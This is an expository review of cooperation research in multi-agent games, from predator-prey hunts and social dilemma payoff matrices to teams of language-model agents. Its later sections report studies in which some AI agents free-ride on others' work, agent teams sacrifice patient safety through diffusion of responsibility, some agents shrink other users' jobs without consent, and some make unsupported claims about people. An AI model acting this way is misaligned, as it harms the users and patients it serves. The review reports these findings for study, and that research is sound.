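Suppose that two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S and the defector receives T. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

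- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection
- R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited
- 2R > T + S, so two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both

Greed and fear are names for incentives here, not feelings. Greed means that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear means that it loses by cooperating with a defector. The three standard dilemmas combine them differently:

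| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Chicken, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, but 1 less if the partner defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 1 more whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching the partner, so the best choice depends on what the partner is likely to do. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q for cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q for defecting, so cooperating is better only if q is above ½.

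Attitudes to risk can decide the outcome of a Stag Hunt. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested this on a 9×9 grid, where two agents pick up a stag or a hare and then meet. If one brings a stag and the other a hare, the agent with the stag gets 0 and the agent with the hare gets 2. Agents with low risk aversion learned to bring stags, while highly risk-averse agents settled on hares.

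A team reward rules out greed because both players always receive the same amount. S therefore equals T, and since R is greater than S, it is also greater than T. Fear can remain, as in the penalty task with a penalty of −2, where R is 10, P is 0, and S and T are both −2. These payoffs meet all the conditions for a social dilemma.

Some mixed-motive hunts fail the conditions. In rush-or-flank with individual rewards, R (0.5) is lower than P (2) if flanking counts as cooperation, and R (2) is lower than S (8) if rushing does. The conditions require two cooperators to do well by making the same choice, which doesn't suit a hunt that needs two roles. Choosing between whole policies can avoid this problem, because two predators following the same policy, such as "flank if the partner is closer to the prey", can take different roles.

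### Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built a grid-world hunt called Wolfpack, in which two predators, the wolves, chase one prey. A wolf captures the prey by touching it. The reward depends on whether the other wolf is within a set distance of the prey, called the capture radius, at that moment:

| Position of the other wolf | Reward for the wolf that touches the prey | Reward for the other wolf |
|---|---|---|
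| Inside the capture radius | r_team | r_team |
| Outside the capture radius | r_lone | 0 |

The rule is based on the idea that scavengers may steal a carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can protect it better. The wolves' rewards coincide only inside the radius. In Wolfpack, a partner's arrival increases the captor's reward whenever r_team is larger than r_lone, whereas under a split reward it would reduce the captor's share.

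A wolf that reaches the prey first still has a reason not to wait for its partner, because the prey may escape. Suppose that r_team is twice r_lone, the partner needs 20 steps to arrive, and the wolf discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, as in the study. Leaving aside later captures, waiting is better only if the prey stays within reach with a probability above 1/(2 × 0.99²⁰), or about 61%. If r_team is five times r_lone, the threshold falls to about 24%.

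Each wolf learned independently with its own deep Q-network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units. A wolf saw 15 cells ahead and 10 to either side, and chose from eight actions, including moving, turning and standing still. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% during training.

Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves within the capture radius when the prey was caught. If both wolves were within the radius for 40% of captures, the average would be 1.4. The average rose with the team reward and with the capture radius. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. Sometimes they met first and went after the prey as a pair, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

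The effect of the team reward is better evidence of learned cooperation than the effect of the radius, because a larger radius can raise the average even if the wolves move exactly as before. A wolf six cells from the prey counts under a radius of six but not under a radius of three.

### How researchers make an empirical payoff matrix

Wolves do not choose between two buttons marked "cooperate" and "defect". To find out which dilemma a version of Wolfpack contains, Leibo and colleagues estimated R, P, S and T from the play of trained wolves. The result is an empirical payoff matrix, and they made it in four steps:

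1. They trained wolves in different versions of the game, some with a large radius and team bonus and others with a small radius and bonus.
2. They labelled the policies from the first group cooperative and those from the second defecting.
3. They drew policies from the two groups and played them against each other for an episode, in every combination of labels.
4. They repeated this with new draws and averaged the rewards for each combination until the averages settled.

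Suppose two cooperative wolves average 20 each per episode and two defecting wolves average 9 each. In a mixed pair, the cooperative wolf averages 6 and the defecting wolf 17. Fear is then 9 − 6 = 3 and greed is 17 − 20 = −3, so this version is a Stag Hunt. If the defecting wolf in a mixed pair averaged 21 instead, greed would be 1 and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Classifying a game near such a boundary takes many episodes, because a small error in one average can change the result.

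Leibo and colleagues did this for many settings of the radius and bonus, and found all three dilemmas in Wolfpack, though some settings produced none. Greed can arise even though the game rewards joint captures more, because a wolf that never waits can catch prey sooner and still collect the team reward whenever its partner happens to be close.

### Why network size had opposite effects in two games

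The same study included Gathering, a grid-world game in which two players collect apples worth 1 each. A player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the shooter during that time. The study measured defection by how often players fired. Players learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly and when hits removed a player for longer. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

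Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners and left the games alone:

| Change to the learner | Defection in Wolfpack | Defection in Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Values later rewards more | More | More |
| Learns from a larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Has a larger neural network | Less | More |

Their explanation for the last row is that the harder behaviour was cooperative in Wolfpack and hostile in Gathering. In Wolfpack, a player must pay attention to its partner to hunt together, but not to hunt alone. In Gathering, a player can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. A larger network made the harder behaviour easier to learn in both games.

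A payoff matrix cannot show this difference because it lists the results of policies, not how hard they are to learn. Making learners more capable can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same Prisoner's Dilemma matrix. For the same reason, a low number of wolves per capture could reflect a lack of skill as much as a response to incentives.

### How much depends on the labels

An empirical payoff matrix is weakest at its second step, where the researcher decides which policies count as cooperative. In Wolfpack, the labels came from the wolves' training conditions. A wolf trained with a large radius may have learned to stop six cells from the prey, which earns no reward when the radius is three. Its low reward beside a defecting wolf would then look like the result of exploitation, even though the cause was a habit learned under the larger radius.

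Leibo and colleagues also describe a way to label policies by their behaviour. The researcher picks a measure, such as how often a player fires, and sets two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. Leibo and colleagues say they need thresholds because cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) uses the same definition for grid-world versions of the Stag Hunt.

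The choice of thresholds can determine the result. In this made-up hunt, a wolf that finds the prey can attack at once, wait briefly for its partner or wait for a long time. Each number is the average reward of the wolf on the left:

| | Partner attacks at once | Partner waits briefly | Partner waits long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks at once | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Waits briefly | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Waits long | 2 | 7 | 10 |

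Under the same hunting rules and rewards, the type of game depends on which strategies a researcher compares. Comparing long waits with immediate attacks gives R = 10, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 5, which is a Stag Hunt. Comparing brief waits with immediate attacks gives 6, 4, 7 and 5, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Comparing long waits (as cooperation) with brief waits (as defection) gives 10, 7, 12 and 6, which is Chicken.

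The finding that Wolfpack contains all three dilemmas therefore applies to Wolfpack with a particular set of trained policies. Researchers could check it by moving the thresholds, labelling policies by behaviour as well as by training conditions, and retraining each policy briefly in the version under test. The classification would be much more convincing if none of these changes altered it. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, describe Wolfpack simply as a Stag Hunt extended in time, which is narrower than the 2017 result.

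### Estimating how much self-interest a game tolerates

Another way to study conflicting interests is to estimate a game's self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep and still do best by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt matrix above, if each player keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, a lone cooperator receives 3(1 − s). When s is below ⅔, this is more than the 1 it would get by defecting. The threshold is also ⅔ in the Chicken matrix and ¾ in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

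In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used trained agents to estimate this level for three grid-world games, none of which was a hunting game. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back faster when more are left nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms that reward different members of the group.

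Each agent learned independently with its own neural network. Training began with one agent and gradually added the others, with no reward sharing. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well in all five runs, but larger groups stripped the patches. Willis and colleagues then lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept in stages, training for another 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage. The agents had to unlearn selfish habits, so a return to cooperation would be stronger evidence than cooperation among agents trained from scratch.

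The table shows the group's average total reward over the five runs, for the shares near the threshold:

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

For each game, Willis and colleagues found the largest share of its own reward that an agent could keep without making the result statistically worse than the best one. This put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. With seven agents, an agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward values its own apples 2.5 times as much as another agent's, and one that keeps 0.25 values them twice as much. Under equal sharing, which has the same effect as a team reward, each agent would keep 0.14.

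The estimate for Clean Up is less certain than the narrow range suggests. The study counted any p-value below 0.1 as a real difference, and the result at 0.29 was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06. With the more common limit of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The data therefore do not clearly show that Clean Up is the harder dilemma.

In another test, agents that had trained alone joined a full group. Those that kept the estimated share of their own reward did better than those with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helped an agent learn what its actions had achieved, which is consistent with the noise problem in large hunting teams. Agents that kept slightly more than the estimated share also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so the measured threshold depends partly on where training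 starts.

A game's reward rules can be misleading about which behaviour helps the group, as in Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so eating red looks selfish and eating green looks cooperative. But sharing rewards did not raise the group's total. When Willis and colleagues mixed policies labelled "cooperator" and "defector", the group did best with one defector, which violates their condition that cooperation always helps the group.

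Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later benefits when others eat the new ones. Eating green was the better choice even for a selfish agent, but agents that trained in the full group from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red. Their failure to learn would have looked like greed to a researcher watching them. A researcher could make the same mistake about wolves that attack alone because they never learned how much reward a joint capture brings.

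### Hunts with room for free-riding

Some hunting games create a more direct conflict than Wolfpack. *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (Phan, 2021) puts two to seven predators on a grid with two prey. A predator that makes a capture alone gets a reward of 1. If others are next to it, including diagonally, each of them, including the captor, gets 0.6. Every predator farther away loses 1, to represent hunger. With two predators, waiting for the partner lowers the captor's reward by 0.4 and raises the partner's by 1.6. With seven, a lone capture lowers the group's total by 5, while a capture with everyone present raises it by 4.2.

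Phan's predators planned each move by simulating possible futures and did not learn across episodes. Ordinary planners went straight for the prey and often left other predators out of the capture, especially in larger groups. Planners that considered how their choices would affect the others' choices tended to wait until the others were close. They excluded others less often and had higher group totals. But a group that catches nothing also excludes nobody, and its score of 0 is higher than the −5 that a group of seven gets from a lone capture. The exclusion rate is therefore evidence of cooperation only when considered together with the number of captures.

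*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a 20×20 grid with 20 hares and three stags. Any hunter can catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, but catching a stag requires a set number of hunters and earns each of them a reward of 5. Each hunter can catch only one animal per episode, so going for a stag is worthwhile if the chance that enough others will join is above 20%. If a stag needs two hunters, a single partner must join more than 20% of the time. If it needs seven and exactly six others are available, each of them must join more than 76% of the time.

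Most hunters inferred the others' targets from their movements and kept recalculating which animal to pursue. Huang and colleagues replaced some of them with hunters that always pursued a stag. When two hunters could catch a stag, these replacements lowered the group's payoff. When a stag required five or six, each replacement raised the payoff, and when it required seven or more, a few made no difference but a larger number did. Persistence helped by making hunters more predictable to each other. It reduced fear, defined as P − S, only indirectly, because the rewards stayed the same.

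Free-riding, in which an agent benefits from others' work without doing its share, can arise only if hunting has a downside for the hunter and those who do not hunt share the benefit. *PredPreyGrass* (HBP1969, 2026) is a simulated ecosystem for experiments on free-riding. Predators eat prey, prey eat grass, and both learn by reinforcement. Agents are rewarded only for reproducing, so if predators hunt together, it is because doing so leads to more offspring. The release includes no results on the rates of cooperation or free-riding.

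A simple calculation shows what such an ecosystem could contain. Suppose that two predators share the food from a capture equally, 5 units each, and that hunting costs a predator 3. Two hunters always succeed, for 2 each. If only one hunts, the result depends on its chance of success alone:

| Chance that a lone hunter succeeds | Lone hunter gets (S) | Free-rider gets (T) | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
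| 30% | −1.5 | 1.5 | Stag Hunt |
| 50% | −0.5 | 2.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 65% | 0.25 | 3.25 | Chicken |

R is 2 and P is 0 in every row, and free-riding on an active partner gives a higher payoff than hunting beside it only in the last two rows. If prey evolve to escape better, a lone hunter's chances fall, and the game can change from one dilemma to another even though the feeding rules stay the same. Researchers would therefore have to remeasure the payoffs as the prey adapt.

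### Mixed-motive platforms from 2026

Pant and Yu's Coopetition-Gym is a set of 20 games for two to six agents, with no grid or prey. At each step, an agent chooses a number that represents how much it cooperates. The games keep payoffs separate from the rewards that agents learn from. An agent's reward can be its own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted part of the others' payoffs, or the group's average payoff.

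Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on every game in all three modes, with seven random seeds each. This design lets researchers change the agents' incentives without changing anything else. It also avoids the problem of labels, because agents choose their degree of cooperation directly. However, agents only have to learn how much to cooperate, not how. Such a game therefore could not reproduce the difference between Wolfpack and Gathering, where one behaviour was harder to carry out than the other.

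The grid games in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) don't involve hunting. They are versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules, which agents have to discover over five trials. The paper also defines greed and fear for larger groups. Fear means that defecting brings a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate. A Schelling diagram shows both by plotting the rewards for cooperating and defecting against the number of other cooperators.

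The agents were language models in groups of five. Guo and colleagues measured how widely each group shared the cleaning by dividing 1 by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the work. If one agent does 60% and two others do 20% each, the result is 1/0.44, or about 2.3 effective cleaners. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

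In a group of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two others had almost stopped. The group did well, but Claude earned far less than in a group of its own copies, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most. Such a loss is visible only when agents have separate rewards. No apples grow unless someone cleans, so, as in the game of Chicken, an agent can do better by working alone than if nobody works. Claude's cleaning therefore doesn't show that it cared about the others' rewards.

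### What team rewards and separate rewards can each show

Giving each predator its own reward makes a game better for studying incentives but worse for testing skill, because greed becomes another possible reason for failure. A team reward rules out that explanation.

| Question | Team reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Can the predators learn to hunt together? | Yes, a direct test | Only if hunting together also pays each of them |
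| Do they exploit a cooperative partner? | Cannot arise | Measurable where T is above R |
| How much shared interest do they need? | Fixed by the rule | Measurable by changing the share they keep |
| Does a predator give up reward to help? | Cannot arise | Measurable where helping costs the helper |

Running the same hunt with a team reward and with separate rewards would distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of incentive. Suppose both wolves are present at 90% of captures under a team reward but only 30% under separate rewards. The wolves can clearly learn to hunt together, so the gap comes from the incentives. If the figure is 30% under both rules, they probably haven't learned how, though with many predators, noise in the team reward could also be the cause.

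Hunting together is often the selfish choice, even when predators receive separate rewards. The wolves in Wolfpack learned only from their own rewards, and they hunted together more when joint captures gave each of them more reward, as self-interest would predict. Versions with greed, in which a wolf gets more reward by defecting against a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it, are more informative about concern for a partner. A wolf that cooperates in these versions may still not have learned to defect, so a researcher would first have to show that it defects when doing so wouldn't reduce its partner's reward.

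## Tests with unfamiliar partners and with language-model agents

Most of the predators in these studies were tested with the partners they had trained with. A good score shows that those agents hunt well together, but not that any one of them could work with a different group. An agent that works alongside people or other companies' software would have to do that. Researchers test this by keeping the game the same and changing the partners.

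### How a team learns a private convention

Under team reward, the rush-or-flank game gives each predator 9 if one rushes and the other flanks, 4 if both rush and 1 if both flank. If one predator always starts on the left and the other on the right, and the left one flanks with probability f, the right one can expect 4 + 5f from rushing and 9 − 8f from flanking. Rushing is therefore better for the right one when f is above 5/13, or about 38%.

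Early in one training run, the left predator happens to flank slightly more often than that. The right predator learns to rush, which makes flanking more rewarding for the left one, and soon the left predator always flanks. In another run, the right predator becomes the flanker by chance, and the teams from both runs earn 9.

Self-play here means testing agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play means mixing agents from different training runs:

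| | Left predator from run 1 (flanks) | Left predator from run 2 (rushes) |
|---|---|---|
| Right predator from run 1 (rushes) | 9 | 4 |
| Right predator from run 2 (flanks) | 1 | 9 |

The predators average 9 in self-play and 2.5 in cross-play. Two predators that each tossed a coin would average 5.75, so the trained predators do worse in cross-play than if they had learned nothing about roles. More training with the same partner would not help, because each predator already follows its own team's rule perfectly. In a longer hunt, teams can develop many conventions like this, such as which prey to chase first or what a message means. Atif and Atif's partner-swap measure can detect them.

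### Joining a team of strangers

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners without having trained with them or agreed on a plan. Barrett, Stone and Kraus studied it in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (2011) by adding a newcomer to a team of predators. The newcomer estimated from its teammates' moves which of several known behaviours they were following, and planned its own moves to fit.

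In rush-or-flank, suppose that a flanker's early steps are sideways 80% of the time and a rusher's 30% of the time. A newcomer on the right starts with even odds that its partner is a flanker. One sideways step raises the probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, and a second raises it to 88%, so the newcomer should rush. If both steps were straight ahead instead, the probability would fall to about 8%, and the newcomer should flank. This method takes time, and it works only if the newcomer's list of behaviours includes something close to what the partner is doing. Two newcomers that adapt to each other may both switch roles at once.

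Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams with changing membership in a continuous arena with two obstacles. Three predators hunt one prey, and the team receives a reward of 1 when at least two of them touch it at the same moment. In each episode, some predators are the agents in training and the rest are strangers. The strangers come from complete teams already trained on the hunt with one of five standard methods, including VDN and QMIX.

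After training, the agents were teamed with new partners. Some were produced by a familiar method with a different random seed, like the two teams in the example above, and others by a method the agents had never encountered. The score is the average over all mixed teams. If teams with one trained agent averaged 0.6 and teams with two averaged 0.8, the score would be 0.7.

The study compared POAM, a method that infers a description of its teammates from what it observes, with two modified versions. The version that trains the agents' individual values to add up to the team's value did best in the hunt when partners were trained with new random seeds. When partners were trained by new methods, a version without that requirement did as well or better in most cases across the hunt and several StarCraft battles. Success with new seeds is therefore weak evidence of success with other kinds of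 partners. The confidence intervals were also wide. Every unfamiliar partner had learned the same hunt, so even those trained by new methods probably differed less from the partners seen in training than a person would.

Unfamiliar opponents raise a similar question, which Tsutsui and colleagues' trial with human-controlled prey also addressed. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, trained a prey in a continuous arena with an unusual goal, which is to be touched by exactly one of three predators. One version of the prey infers the predators' strategies and adapts to them, while the other learns a single strategy for all of them. The table shows the median number of successful touches:

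| Prey | Familiar predators | Held-out predators |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the predators | 2,765 | 2,749 |
| Uses one strategy | 2,239 | 2,369 |

The adaptive prey's score fell by less than 1% against the held-out predators, but this probably overstates how well it transferred. The prey with one strategy did better against these predators, so they were probably easier to deal with. The adaptive prey's lead shrank from 526 to 380, which suggests that some of its advantage depended on knowing its opponents. Its network also had more than twice as many parameters, so the lead may not come entirely from adaptation.

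### Melting Pot's tests among unfamiliar agents

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard way to test agents with unfamiliar players, with more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like and by any method, but the agents never meet the test's other players during training. The agents under test are called the focal population, and the unfamiliar players are called the background population. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

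Each scenario mixes the two populations. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions. All the agents have already learned the map and the rules, so a drop in score comes mainly from the unfamiliar partners.

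Melting Pot has four predator-prey maps. Prey earn a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 18 for eating an acorn, but an acorn takes a long time to eat, and prey cannot move while eating it. Predators earn reward by eating prey. They have a higher top speed than prey but tire sooner, and they cannot enter tall grass, although they can reach one cell into it.

Prey can protect each other by staying close together. When a predator tries to eat a prey, the game counts the predators and prey within three cells, leaving out any prey that are eating an acorn. The attempt fails if there are more prey than predators. Three prey are safe from two predators until one of the prey starts eating an acorn, which evens the count. As in Wolfpack, a second predator nearby can help with a capture.

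| Map | Predators | Prey | Layout | One of its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley Hunt | 5 | 8 | Apples in a maze with dead ends | Focal predators must block the prey's way out of a narrow passage |
| Open | 3 | 10 | A large field of apples and acorns | Focal prey can graze as a herd or carry acorns to safety |
| Orchard | 5 | 8 | Apples and acorns in separate areas | One focal predator must guard whichever area the others neglect |
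| Random Forest | 5 | 8 | Acorns only, with no fully safe grass | One focal prey must stay close to seven unfamiliar prey |

These are mixed-motive games. A predator can eat another predator, which earns no reward but removes a competitor for the prey. In Alley Hunt, this also leaves fewer predators to block the prey's escape, so focal predators that have learned to eliminate rivals may catch fewer prey as a group.

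Agapiou and colleagues trained each of three learning methods three times on every game, for a billion steps per agent. A fairly simple method called ACB did best on average. The agents scored close to random in several groups of games, including the cooking games. The predator-prey maps were not among those groups, but scores in most of the remaining games still left much room for improvement. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of its competent partners' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

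Agents that trained on the average reward of all players did worse overall than agents that trained on their own reward. Agapiou and colleagues cite the credit assignment problem and lazy agents as reasons. Averaging helped in some social dilemmas, and in Clean Up only agents trained this way did clearly better than random.

Agapiou and colleagues rescale each scenario's results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents compared include a random agent and an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario and should mark the upper limit. In the Random Forest test with one focal prey, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so a high rescaled score there may reflect only a tiny improvement. The three methods also had little tuning, so their scores are a rough guide to what standard methods could do in 2022, not a limit on what agents can learn.

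### What researchers mean by cooperative AI

Cooperative AI covers much more than scoring well as a team. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, group the abilities that agents need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A hunt with a team reward exercises some of them:

| Ability | What it involves | What the hunt exercises |
|---|---|---|
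| Understanding | Predicting what others will do, and what they know and want | Predicting a partner's moves; both receive the same reward, so there are no different aims to infer |
| Communication | Sharing information that others can use and trust | Sending useful messages, if the rules allow any; a predator gains nothing by misleading its partner |
| Commitment | Making promises or threats that others can believe | Very little, because no predator gains by breaking a promise |
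| Institutions | Rules, roles and norms that organize a group | Simple conventions, such as who flanks, which need no enforcement |

A predator with a fixed partner has less need to learn to read its partner's behaviour, because it can memorize one convention instead. Memorizing is less useful with new partners. New partners do not give the predator a reason to break promises, however; that requires separate rewards.

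Agapiou and colleagues later listed negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, leadership and trust among the ways people cooperate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report that divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Of these, only miscoordination is possible among predators with a team reward.

### Language models in hunting and coordination games

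Language-model agents usually join a team they have not trained with. They can read the rules and explain a plan in words, so they need not discover a convention by trial and error. But copies of one model that receive the same prompt have the same problem as two predators that share a policy, because they have no instruction about who should take which role.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how much a small difference between agents can help. Groups of nine agents chose where to send requests and could complete up to eight jobs per group. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the prompt contained no number, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number.

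Agents chose the option labelled A about as often with different numbers (158 times out of 216) as with a shared number (160 times), but the different numbers changed which agents in each group chose it. Nine groups completed all eight jobs with different numbers, and none did with a shared number. A Gemini model also improved, but a model called Haiku chose A every time in all three conditions. In rush-or-flank, agents could decide who flanks in the same way if they use the private numbers they are given.

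Researchers have also put language models into pursuit games. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), one language model assigns roles and targets to a whole team of pursuers, and another team receives its assignments in the same way. This tests strategic planning, but the members of a team do not have to agree on roles among themselves. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) uses a ChatGPT model as a single prey in a continuous arena. The prey has no partner and must reach a goal without being caught by its opponent.

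*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) uses a task closer to the hunts in this literature. Two hunters on a 5×5 grid can pursue hares or work together to catch a stag. A language model stands in for a human hunter, and the researchers examine whether its choices match those of experts and whether it can make a sensible sequence of moves. A realistic stand-in would be useful for training agents to work with people, because recruiting human partners for millions of episodes is expensive.

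*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) tests how well language models coordinate without a central planner on a two-dimensional grid, where each model sees and communicates only over a short distance. The models coordinated to some extent but generally struggled. These results date from May 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) does not use a predator-prey game, but its design would suit one. Language models play a six-player game in which the group faces a shared risk. In some games, a model plays with five partners that follow fixed rules, so the researchers can calculate its best response exactly. In others, two models play together, with one filling between one and five of the six seats. A model that cooperates equally with every kind of partner may be following a habit rather than responding to the situation, and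 testing it only with copies of itself could not reveal this.

### Teams of language models on practical tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams whose members share a goal, as predators with a team reward do. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

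The agents had to choose between safety, measured by the share of sepsis cases their program caught, and savings. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

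Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and leaves problems with the whole to the others. They used a language model to record from the transcripts whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer significant.

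This analysis cannot rule out that something else caused both the behaviours and the scores, and it explained the recommender results less well. The experiments that changed the team are stronger evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program often helped, and combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably close the gap. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

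Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents with less in common. Each agent served a different user, and all of them drew on a shared resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the team members could send messages:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
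|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the remaining setting, agents arranged group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

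The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, agents in larger teams were less likely to act at all. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, although the scenarios also changed with team size. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent, while Opus 5 never did.

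In the group orders, messages often arrived too late. A user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of episodes, but that agent could see it when ordering in only 47–67% of them. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, agents also made claims about people that their information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these claims lowered the scores.

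Teams sometimes did better with less communication. In the same clinic episodes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Both groups could still share information through patient notes. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

### Which of these failures a hunt could reveal

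Some of these failures have counterparts in a predator-prey game with a team reward, while others need features that such a game lacks:

| Failure in a language-model team | Could the hunt reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer agents act as the team grows | Yes, if some predators stop contributing |
| Each agent does its part and nobody checks the whole | Partly, if no predator covers an open exit |
| A message arrives after the decision | Yes, if the game delays messages |
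| An agent overrides another user's wishes | No, because the predators have no separate interests |
| An agent invents facts about a user | No, because the predators do not speak for anyone |
| A team gives up safety for savings | No, unless the game has a second goal to trade against captures |

Similar failures can also have different causes. A predator may stop contributing because it never learned how to help from a noisy team reward. The language models were not trained on their team's results, and some did not intervene in problems because they were following narrow instructions. Better credit assignment could therefore help the predator without helping the language-model team.

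A researcher could bring the two closer by assigning each predator an exit to guard and leaving one exit unassigned. The hunt would show a simple form of diffusion of responsibility if a predator covered the open exit whenever it saw prey heading there while hunting alone, but ignored it in a team. Language models would suit this test better than predators that learn only from reward, because the agents would have to follow instructions.

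### Whether a testbed has to predict deployed behaviour

Defenders of simple games reply that a testbed should isolate one difficulty rather than reproduce the world. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* acknowledges that its flat grid leaves out much of reality, but defends it as a way to study the basic mechanisms of coordination. Agapiou and colleagues agree that measuring AI's social effects in the real world will always be desirable, but argue that simulated societies can let researchers study social questions earlier, before anyone deploys the agents.

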